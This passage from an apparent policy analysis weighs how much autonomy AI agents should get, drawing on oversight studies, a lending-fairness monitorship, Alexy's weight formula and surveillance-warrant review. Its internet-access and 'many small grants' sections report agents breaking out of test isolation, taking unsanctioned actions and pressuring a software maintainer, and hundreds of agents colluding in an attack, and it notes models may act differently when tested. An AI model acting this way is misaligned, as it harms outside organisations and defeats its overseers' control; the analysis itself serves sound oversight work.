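A larger trial helps, but the burden of proof can still decide the outcome. This table assumes 1,240 emails per design and a 3-point margin:

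| Measured result for approval | Plausible range | If supporters of approval bear the burden | If the deployer bears the burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2 points better to 2 worse | Unsupervised agent fails | Unsupervised agent fails |
| 2 points worse | Equal to 4 worse | Unsupervised agent passes | Unsupervised agent fails |
| 6 points worse | 4 to 8 worse | Unsupervised agent passes | Unsupervised agent passes |

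If supporters of human approval bear the burden of proof, a deployer that wants an unsupervised agent has an incentive to run a tiny trial or none at all. Putting the burden on the deployer removes that incentive. It also fits the general rule in the courts and under the GDPR that whoever intrudes must justify the intrusion.

The deployer can show this with a fairly small trial when approval is much worse. If the unsupervised agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and approval only 80 percent, about 315 emails per design will usually show a shortfall of more than 3 points. If approval succeeds 84 percent of the time, the trial needs about 1,540 emails per design, and at 86 percent it needs about 13,000. A small organisation may never receive that many. It would then have to keep the approval step even though the true shortfall is slightly more than 3 points. That takes some staff time, but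 the organisation can reverse the mistake later.

### Do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human approval is the most commonly suggested alternative, but the evidence for it is poor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The algorithms mostly advised officials, but newer studies of agents support a similar conclusion.

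Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the AI company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject the agent's actions. Once per session, the vendor replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected that command only 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers and the check together would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

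Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in place of manual approval. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Real users don't seem much more attentive, since they approve 97 percent of the agent's requests. But most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes people miss.

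People did better than an automated reviewer in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40 percent of those 7. With an automated reviewer, about 46 percent went through.

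A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It let through about 60 percent, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved what the agent asked for. The required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups, so the groups differed mainly in how much the agent did without a mandate.

The two studies reached different results on automated checks, perhaps because software recognises a destructive command more easily than an action the user merely didn't request. Neither gives an office much reason to assume its staff will catch most wrong replies.

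User review can fail partly because of what users are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

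An approval step doesn't show that an unsupervised agent is unnecessary if reviewers approve replies with little scrutiny, because the step then barely reduces the intrusion and makes the system work less well. Suppose the agent writes 100 seriously wrong replies among 10,000, and reviewers catch 14 percent of them, as the coding testers did. The office still sends 86 of the wrong replies, and all 10,000 people wait longer.

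A deployer could exploit this by giving reviewers too many replies and too little time, then reporting that approval doesn't work. A fair trial has to test approval as a competent office would run it. The office could plant known errors among the drafts to measure how many its staff catch, and use software to stop any planted error from being sent. It could also ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. The rate may be higher because plans need changing more often, but people do seem to read them.

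To justify an agent with no checks at all, the office would have to show more than that approval fails. It would also have to compare its proposal with a design in which an automated check forbids some actions, because that design also grants less autonomy.

### What usage data can and can't show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and with agents that customers built on its models. New users of the coding agent let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, that share exceeded 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

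Experienced users may be monitoring agents instead of approving their actions. This suggests another less autonomous alternative, in which a person watches the agent and can stop it. This design suits programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it before release. It would help less with office work, because an email goes out instantly and nobody can recall it.

Agents also work alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Among customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of actions. This is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering,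 so the averages are weak evidence about offices that answer the public.

From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This does not show that less supervision works as well, because the model and the product were also improving and nobody ran the same tasks with and without the extra interventions. If staff had kept intervening as often, the success rate might still have doubled, or risen even further.

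Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. The studies of reviewers support that conclusion about blanket approval. But usage data mainly show how much autonomy people choose to grant, and a tired user may choose the same setting as a well-informed one.

### The search for fairer lending models

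American lenders have come closest to running this kind of comparison. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lending rule can be unlawful even if the lender applies it to everyone and does not intend to discriminate. A court asks whether the rule disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The last question is close to the necessity step, except that in litigation the people challenging the rule must show that such an alternative exists.

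Upstart, an online lending platform, uses AI to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. Its data includes applicants' education, and in 2020 two advocacy groups objected that this could disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. That December, the groups and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor was to look for less discriminatory practices that would "maintain" the model's predictiveness.

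Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants'. The monitor treated a gap of that size as a reason to search for alternatives, not as proof of illegal discrimination. It retrained the model many times with different combinations of existing variables and different technical settings, and measured each version's approval gap and prediction error.

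The monitor then had to decide how much extra error was acceptable. It estimated that the original model's average error would typically vary by up to 10 points if Upstart measured it on a different sample of loans. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within 10 points of the original could serve the business equally well.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
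| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Small enough to need no further search |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 2 fell within the margin, and the monitor would likely have recommended it. Model 4 did more for Black applicants but fell outside the margin. The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right, an assumption the monitor knew was false.

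A further test suggested that small differences in error may not last. The monitor trained two simpler models on older loans. On loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the other, but on loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used information from later loans to choose which variables to drop.

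### How much accuracy may a lender lose?

Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the 10-point margin. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the dispute, which was unresolved when the monitorship ended. Upstart argued that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also wanted to measure the difference between two models directly, rather than check whether the alternative fell within the original's range of uncertainty.

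Upstart measured the difference in a better way. When two models are tested on the same loans, an unusually difficult sample raises the error of both, so the difference between them can be clear even if each model's error varies a great deal. But the monitor was right that a clear difference can still be too small to matter. A lender can address both points by measuring the difference directly and comparing it with a margin based on what matters in practice.

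The monitor based its margin on uncertainty in the data, so the margin shrinks as the data improves. With 15 rounds of testing instead of 5, the monitor calculated a margin closer to 5 points. With enough testing, the same alternative could fail without becoming any less useful to the business.

Upstart's own practice is a better starting point. It typically doesn't update its model for an improvement of less than 1 point, because the gain would not justify the change. This suggests it can accept a loss of about 1 point, although the cost of switching explains part of its reluctance. Some other lenders reject an alternative only if it performs worse by more than the drop they would tolerate in a model already in use.

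A lender that requires an alternative to match its original model's performance exactly will rarely adopt one. It has tuned the original to score as well as possible on its chosen measure, so almost any other version scores lower. Relman Colfax warns that even an elaborate testing programme may then become "window-dressing". A deployer can create the same bias by spending months refining the instructions for an unsupervised agent, then making the supervised version by adding an approval step on the last day. For a fair comparison, it has to put similar effort into both designs.

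The case also shows that outsiders depend on the organisation they question. The monitor could test alternatives only because Upstart gave it data and access to the model. Someone who complains about an office's agent usually has neither, which is another reason to make the deployer run the trial.

### US law since 2025

The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support for this search. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, traces it to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to stop using disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the doctrine from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal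 Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing the doctrine.

The rule may not last. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

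The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rule, although lenders are challenging it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). So the lending precedent remains useful as a method, but an American lender now has less reason to fear federal enforcement if it never looks for an alternative.

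### Rare harms

A trial large enough to compare success rates can easily miss a rare disaster. If the office sends 1,240 replies without a serious leak of personal data, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 400. The office would need about 30,000 replies without a serious leak to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Comparing two designs takes far more data. Suppose the unsupervised agent leaks data once in 10,000 replies, and requiring human approval halves that rate. Showing that the design with approval leaks less often would take about 370,000 replies for each design. Few offices could run such a trial, and none should want to, because it would mean waiting for leaks to happen.

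Planted errors make rare events common enough to study. This is how the vendor was able to measure reactions to dangerous commands with one command per session. But planted errors only test dangers somebody has imagined. An office may plant emails with hidden instructions and never think to test what the agent does when two customers share a name.

### New models and behaviour under test

Results can also go out of date before anyone uses them. Upstart replaced its lending model before the monitor had finished its analysis, so the monitor could recommend only that Upstart apply the method to later versions. When Anthropic published a comparison with a rival's coding agent, it noted that the rival had released a new version the week before. If an office needs 74 working days to test a 1-point margin, its supplier may change the model during the test.

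A new model can change the answer in either direction. It might write such good drafts that staff can approve them in seconds, making approval as fast as letting the agent send them alone. It might also make mistakes so rarely that reviewers stop looking for them. The deployer therefore has to repeat the comparison after a major update, and a wider margin may be worth accepting if it makes the trial short enough to repeat.

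It is harder to correct for staff and agents behaving differently during a test. Staff may check replies more carefully during a month-long trial than in their second year of approving them. AI models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, so an agent that is cautious with invented customers may be less cautious with real ones. Testers can give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested by recording what it would have sent in reply to real emails, while staff approve everything that is actually sent. But this can't show how people would have reacted to the unapproved replies, or what the agent would have done next.

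The office therefore cannot fully settle before deployment whether requiring approval would work as well. If it lets the agent send replies alone, it can route a random 5 percent of emails through approval and compare the results each month. If it keeps approval, it can keep planting errors to check whether its reviewers are still reading.

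## How can benefits be weighed against harms that are uncertain or very large?

An office that counts its late replies still can't run a trial long enough to learn how often its agent will leak somebody's file, yet it has to weigh that danger against faster replies at the balancing step. Alexy's *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) sets out a formula for such comparisons, based on decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

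### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy grades each side of a conflict as light, moderate or serious. When the German court considered health warnings on tobacco, it treated the duty to print them as a light burden on producers. The health risks of smoking were serious, so the warnings easily passed.

A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court saw the award as a serious burden on free expression. It rejected damages for "born Murderer" because the phrase was part of a running joke about people's birth names and caused the officer moderate harm at most. It let the damages for "cripple" stand because that insult seriously humiliated him.

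To show the structure of such reasoning, Alexy gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4 and combines three factors on each side:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the harm to a right and the bottom line describes the benefit.

- *I* is intensity, meaning how badly the measure would harm the right, or how much people would lose without the measure.
- *A* is abstract weight, meaning how important the right or interest is apart from the case. Life, for example, has more abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes.
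- *R* is the reliability of the evidence. It is 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

The measure fails if *W* is above 1, because the harm outweighs the benefit, and passes if *W* is below 1. Alexy leaves ties to discretion, which in constitutional cases helps mark the boundary between courts and the legislature. A private deployer has no democratic mandate to break a tie in its own favour, so a gate would need a rule for ties. If the deployer bears the burden of justification, a tie should count as a failure.

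The German court's ruling on cannabis illustrates how the formula handles uncertainty. The court upheld a criminal ban despite uncertain evidence that it was needed. Alexy scores the danger to public health at no more than 4 and the evidence for it at 1/2, which gives a product of at most 2. The ban's effect on liberty was certain, so the ban could pass only if that effect scored 2 or less. The court did not score the effect, so Alexy infers from the verdict that it met this limit. People must still make the judgments that the formula checks for consistency.

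### Why a poorly understood disaster scores low

Suppose the office's agent is allowed to read every customer's file and send replies on its own. A mass leak would be a serious harm, scoring 4. A trial has confirmed that replies are faster, which is a moderate benefit, scoring 2. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, and the result depends on the evidence about leaks.

| Evidence that the agent could cause a mass leak | Calculation | *W* | Result |
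| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | (4 × 1) / (2 × 1) | 2 | The harm wins |
| Plausible | (4 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) | 1 | Tie |
| Not evidently false | (4 × 1/4) / (2 × 1) | 0.5 | The benefit wins |

The last row shows a problem with using the formula for rare disasters. Evidence about a disaster is usually weak before the first one happens, so the formula discounts the harm while there is still time to prevent it. The formula also rewards deployers for not testing, since an office can keep the score at 1/4 if it never tests for leaks but has to raise it if it tests and finds a weakness.

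The reliability of the evidence is also different from the probability of harm. Suppose extensive testing has established that the agent will cause a serious leak once in 10,000 replies. The evidence is now certain, so *W* is 2 and the agent fails. By the same reasoning, the office would have to stop its staff from sending replies, since they occasionally send files to the wrong address too. The office could lower the intensity score to reflect the small probability, but Alexy gives no rule for how much to lower it.

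The three-step scale also caps how much a harm can count, so a leak of one person's medical record and a leak of everybody's could both score 4. Alexy describes a finer scale of nine steps, each worth twice the one before, from 1 to 256. On this scale, a benefit in the middle of the moderate range scores 16 and a very serious harm scores 256. At a reliability of 1/4, the harm still counts for 64 and outweighs the benefit by four to one, which reverses the three-step result on the same evidence.

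The numbers are fragile, but Alexy introduced them only to illustrate judgments that nobody can measure precisely. Riehm objects that the formula's scales are not transparent and that its arithmetic breaks mathematical rules. The formula seems more useful to a deployer as a list of judgments to record separately. An assessor who has to record both "serious harm" and "weak evidence" can't describe a possible disaster only as "unlikely".

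### What a precautionary rule would change

A precautionary rule forbids using uncertainty as a reason to ignore a serious danger. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage.

For an agent, the assessor could set the reliability of the evidence for a serious, irreversible harm at 1 once that harm is plausible. In the example, *W* rises from 1 to 2 when the evidence is plausible, and the agent fails the test unless the office rules out the danger or narrows the grant. Alexy's own theory offers some support for this rule, since it includes the principle that the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its underlying premises must be. One premise of letting the agent read every file is that it will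 not leak them. The formula arguably departs from this principle when it gives a serious harm less weight because the evidence is poor.

The usual objection is that caution has dangers too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued at length. If the office advises people in debt, someone might lose their home because an answer came late. An assessor who gives full weight to every plausible serious harm may score both sides a 4 and be unable to decide.

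A precautionary rule therefore needs a trigger that excludes harms based on speculation alone. It could require the assessor to describe, step by step, how the agent's permissions would lead to the harm. The rule would apply to an agent that reads files and emails strangers, because a hidden instruction could make it send the files out, but not to a program that can only send the opening hours.

The office can also limit how large the harm could get without knowing how likely it is. If the agent can open at most 50 files a day and someone checks its log each morning, the worst leak before the next check is 50 files. An assessor can verify that limit far more easily than an estimate that a mass leak will happen once in a million replies.

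### Do rights and benefits share a scale?

The formula assumes that somebody can grade a leaked medical record and a faster reply on the same scale. In 1988, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Philosophers call benefits and harms like these incommensurable because they have no common measure.

Stavros Tsakyrakis objects in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that talk of weights makes a moral decision look like a measurement, so judges may skip the argument about which interests should count at all. For example, even intense hostility towards a minority's religion is no reason to restrict its worship. Francisco Urbina argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that if balancing means getting the most value overall, it needs a common measure that doesn't exist,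 and if it means open-ended moral reasoning, it gives judges little guidance.

Alexy replies that judges compare how much 12,000 marks and an insult each matter from the point of view of the constitution, and never compare the two directly. Lawyers who argue about what the constitution requires assume that one of them can be wrong, so they already share that point of view. They then need only a rough scale, such as light, moderate and serious.

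Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, argues in *Proportionality* (2012) that judges should weigh benefits and harms by their social importance, counting only what the measure under review adds. If an office's unsupervised agent answers 97 percent of emails on time and a supervised one answers 92 percent, the office may count only the extra 5 percentage points as the benefit of removing supervision. It has to weigh that benefit against the extra harm that supervision would have prevented.

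These replies work well in extreme cases. Most people would agree that saving a clerk an hour a week does not justify exposing thousands of medical records. Urbina's dilemma remains in less extreme cases, because two careful assessors can agree on every fact and still grade the harm differently.

Alexy's answer is also harder to apply in a company than in a court, because judges can look to a constitution to decide what matters, while a company may give great weight to its own payroll savings. The gate's rules would have to specify which benefits count. Benefits and risks are easiest to compare when they fall on the same people, because the office can at least ask them whether they would accept the risk for the benefit.

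### Would it have helped to ask about internet access?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations run by several bodies. Before weighing the dangers of internet access, an evaluator could have asked whether the agents needed it. Asking this would probably have made a difference in one of these cases, but in the others only if someone had also checked that the barriers worked.

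The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and do what a capable human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

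AISI could have given the agents less autonomy by letting them reach only the sites that held their tools, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI might have objected that this would make the evaluation less realistic, but it would have had to explain which results depended on open access. AISI says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now says internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default".

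An assessor using the weight formula might well have approved the access. AISI did not anticipate that agents would target real people, so an assessor in June could have scored the evidence at 1/4. The necessity step doesn't require this score, because if restricted access serves the evaluation equally well, there is no reason to accept even a tiny risk from open access.

Anthropic's case was different because nobody had decided that its agents needed the internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents. An assessor applying a necessity test would have been told, correctly, that the agents did not need access, and the connection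 would have stayed open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also contrasts the partner's misconfigured environment with the access that AISI granted on purpose.

OpenAI also intended its agents to be isolated, with only narrow access. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four unnamed services.

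| Evaluation | Intended access | What went wrong | Would asking about necessity have mattered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Open internet | AISI kept an old decision for more capable models | Probably |
| Anthropic | No internet | The connection was open by mistake | Only if someone had tested the connection |
| OpenAI | Isolated environment | The agents broke out | Only if it had led to a stronger barrier |

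A gate has to cover what an agent can reach as well as what its deployer has written down. An assessor can check the agent's reach by trying to connect to an outside site from the agent's environment.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as its reasons. The change makes it harder for another developer to call live access indispensable without evidence, though it doesn't prove that offline training works equally well, since OpenAI may have accepted some loss for the sake of safety.

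Even a ban on access needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, their findings included new paths to the internet.

### Many small grants

A deployer can pass every assessment and still end up with a dangerous agent if it adds permissions one at a time. Suppose each new permission adds a 1-in-200 chance per year of a serious leak, and the assessing office reasonably accepts that risk each time. After 20 permissions, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9.5 percent if the risks are independent.

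The total harm is not necessarily disproportionate, because the benefits add up too. But it can become disproportionate if harm grows faster than benefit, as can happen when each new permission combines with the earlier ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents' risks often emerge as they gain new abilities to act, which may have little to do with their original purpose. The office should therefore reassess the whole grant each time it adds a permission, not just the new permission.

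A 2005 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is a precedent for this. Police had tracked a suspect by satellite while also using other kinds of surveillance. The court allowed the tracking but warned that several measures, each acceptable alone, could together intrude too far, and that the authorities had to coordinate them.

Harm can also build up across agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An assessment of one agent's permissions would have missed much of this danger.

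Agents at separate organisations can also fail together. Suppose a thousand offices each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious leak this year. If their agents fail independently, about one office will have a leak, and its regulator can deal with it. If they all use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, there may be no leaks for centuries and then a thousand in a week. The average number of leaks is the same, but no regulator could handle a thousand at once. An office can't discover this shared risk from its own assessment, so the regulator would have to track how many deployers rely on each model.

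### The argument that rivals will deploy anyway

A company may argue that holding back its agent protects nobody because its competitors will deploy theirs. In Alexy's terms, this reduces the intensity of the harm, since people would suffer it whatever the company did.

Whether that is true depends on who would be harmed. Only the office answers mail addressed to it, so another organisation's agent can't leak its files. The argument is stronger for a company whose customers would move to a faster competitor with a less careful agent, because the company's restraint might leave the same people worse off. The company would need evidence that its customers would leave and that the competitor's agent is at least as dangerous.

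Even if a company can show that deploying an agent first would win it customers, its competitors can make the same argument, so a regulator who accepted it would have to approve them all. Suppose three companies deploy agents for this reason. Each may end up with the customers it started with, while the public bears the risks of three agents. An assessor should therefore give little weight to an advantage that disappears when rivals copy it, but may count lasting benefits such as faster service.

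A common rule solves this problem better than separate assessments, because no company falls behind its competitors by obeying it. Anthropic has called for a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of frontier AI development, partly to give safety research time to catch up.

A company can sometimes slow down or spend more on safety when its rivals don't. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. But OpenAI acted after a serious incident, so its example is weak evidence that a company would take such steps before one.

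### Acts that no agent may perform

A legislature can avoid case-by-case weighing for some acts by forbidding agents to perform them. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes an EU list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could cover sales of a company's core assets, changes to its corporate structure and commitments above a set value, such as 1 million euros. German law already sets similar limits for human representatives, so a general commercial agent has no authority to sell the whole business or its land.

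Hacker and Holweg want the list because an attacker could manipulate an agent into a ruinous commitment. The list would protect the company and those who trade with it, but not a customer whose file the agent leaks. To protect customers, the office would also have to list acts such as permanently deleting records or sending someone's file to a third party.

Outside the list, Hacker and Holweg would give agents broad authority. A company's internal limits on its agent would not bind the people the agent deals with unless they knew, or should have known, about them. Companies could announce these limits through a "traffic light" label that people and other agents can read. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave misleading information about bereavement fares. A label could have shown that the chatbot was allowed to sell tickets but not to grant discounts.

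A fixed ban requires no estimate of how likely a disaster is, so a deployer can't escape it with a low risk score. But an agent can still get around it in small steps. An agent barred from any commitment above 1 million euros could make a thousand commitments of 2,000 euros each. The ban would need to limit the total as well as each transaction.

A ban on unapproved actions takes the least staff time when the action is rare. If the office deletes old records ten times a year and each approval takes 15 minutes, the approvals take two and a half hours a year. An agent that deletes records without approval would almost certainly fail the necessity step, so a legislature could ban unapproved deletion by rule instead of requiring an assessment each time. Approving 300 emails a day at two minutes each would take ten hours of staff time daily, so the office needs the full test for email.

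Someone also has to decide when an agent or its developer has broken a limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy from April 2025, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, AI safety experts said the company might already have passed its own limits, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A list of forbidden acts is easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model's capabilities are "Critical" but are much less likely to disagree about whether an agent has deleted a record.

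## Does it help if someone independent must approve?

An office that writes its own DPIA can approve its own agent, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has passed the limits in its safety policy. By contrast, a judge in Britain has to approve the most intrusive warrants for secret surveillance before officials can use them, and a special court in the United States has to approve wiretaps on suspected spies. Both countries publish annual counts of the applications that judges refused or changed.

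### How British judges review a warrant

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept somebody's calls applies to a minister for a warrant. The minister must decide that the warrant is necessary for a purpose such as national security and that the interception is proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews both conclusions. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this a "double-lock", because neither a minister nor a police chief can issue such a warrant until a commissioner approves it.

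The Act requires both the minister and the commissioner to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result. It also requires the commissioner to apply the principles of judicial review, which could have limited the check to whether the minister's decision was rational. In 2018 the commissioners announced that they would examine necessity and proportionality more closely than that.

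A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the most senior commissioner to decide. In an urgent case the minister may issue the warrant first. A commissioner must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses.

The latest figures are in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025):

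| Type of application | Considered by a commissioner | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking of particular devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Interception of particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
| Keeping confidential lawyer-client material | 144 | 3 |
| Classes of bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| Other types that a commissioner can refuse | 886 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

Commissioners therefore approved 99.8 percent of applications. They asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applicants won approval by supplying more information or revising the application. Refusals and requests for clarification together affected at most about 1.5 percent of applications.

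Commissioners also decide whether police officers may stay undercover for more than a year. Before each renewal, IPCO inspects the operation and reports on it. Commissioners refused none of these renewals in 2024 either, but the procedure would suit AI agents well. If an agent's grant of autonomy expired after a year, an inspector could read the agent's logs before the grant was renewed. The reviewer would then know which permissions the agent had used, instead of relying on a forecast as a reviewer must before deployment.

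### Two counts of the same American court

A 1978 law created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears applications to wiretap or search people suspected of working for foreign powers. A judge must find probable cause for that suspicion, and a senior official must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. This certificate resembles the necessity step, but the judge can reject it only if the target is American and the certificate is clearly erroneous.

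The government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court objects, the government can revise or withdraw the application before filing the final version. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of figures for 2025, one based on final applications and one on drafts.

Of the final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them but modified eight, or about 3 percent. The other count, compiled by the courts' administrators, covers 257 drafts for surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so 39 percent were not granted as proposed.

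The drafts are better evidence of the court's influence than the final applications, because they include changes the government made after hearing the judges' concerns. Someone who saw only the final applications would conclude that the judges hardly ever intervene.

The American figure of 39 percent doesn't show that American judges are stricter than British commissioners, because in Britain a minister can turn down weak applications before a commissioner sees them. The American total also combines cases where a judge halved the length of a wiretap with cases where a judge corrected the wording of an order.

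### Why nearly every application can pass

An approval rate of 99.8 percent is consistent with reviewers who sign everything, but also with reviewers who are strict and predictable. An agency that applies hundreds of times a year soon learns what strict reviewers reject, and its lawyers stop sending such applications. The reviewers then have a large effect on what the agency does, even though they refuse almost nothing.

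Comparing the first draft of an application with the final version helps to tell these explanations apart, if somebody records what changed. For agents, the useful figure would be the number of applications that lost a permission, gained an approval step or received a shorter time limit between the two.

A regulator could also test the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each approve 998 of 1,000 applications. The regulator then adds 50 invented applications that should fail the necessity step, perhaps because the applicant's own trial found that staff approval worked just as well. If one reviewer rejects 45 of these and the other rejects two, only the first is reading carefully. Planting false applications in a surveillance court would be awkward, but an invented application for an email agent harms nobody if the regulator cancels any approval.

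Someone can also check applications after they are approved. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. The Inspector General then compared 25 other approved applications with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, though the department later judged nearly all of these problems immaterial.

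The judges could not have found most of these errors, because they saw only what the government gave them. British judges have the same problem. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" by MI5, the domestic intelligence service, in a case where the High Court and a tribunal received false evidence. The case concerned a human informant rather than a warrant application, but the commissioners who review those applications also depend on what MI5 tells them.

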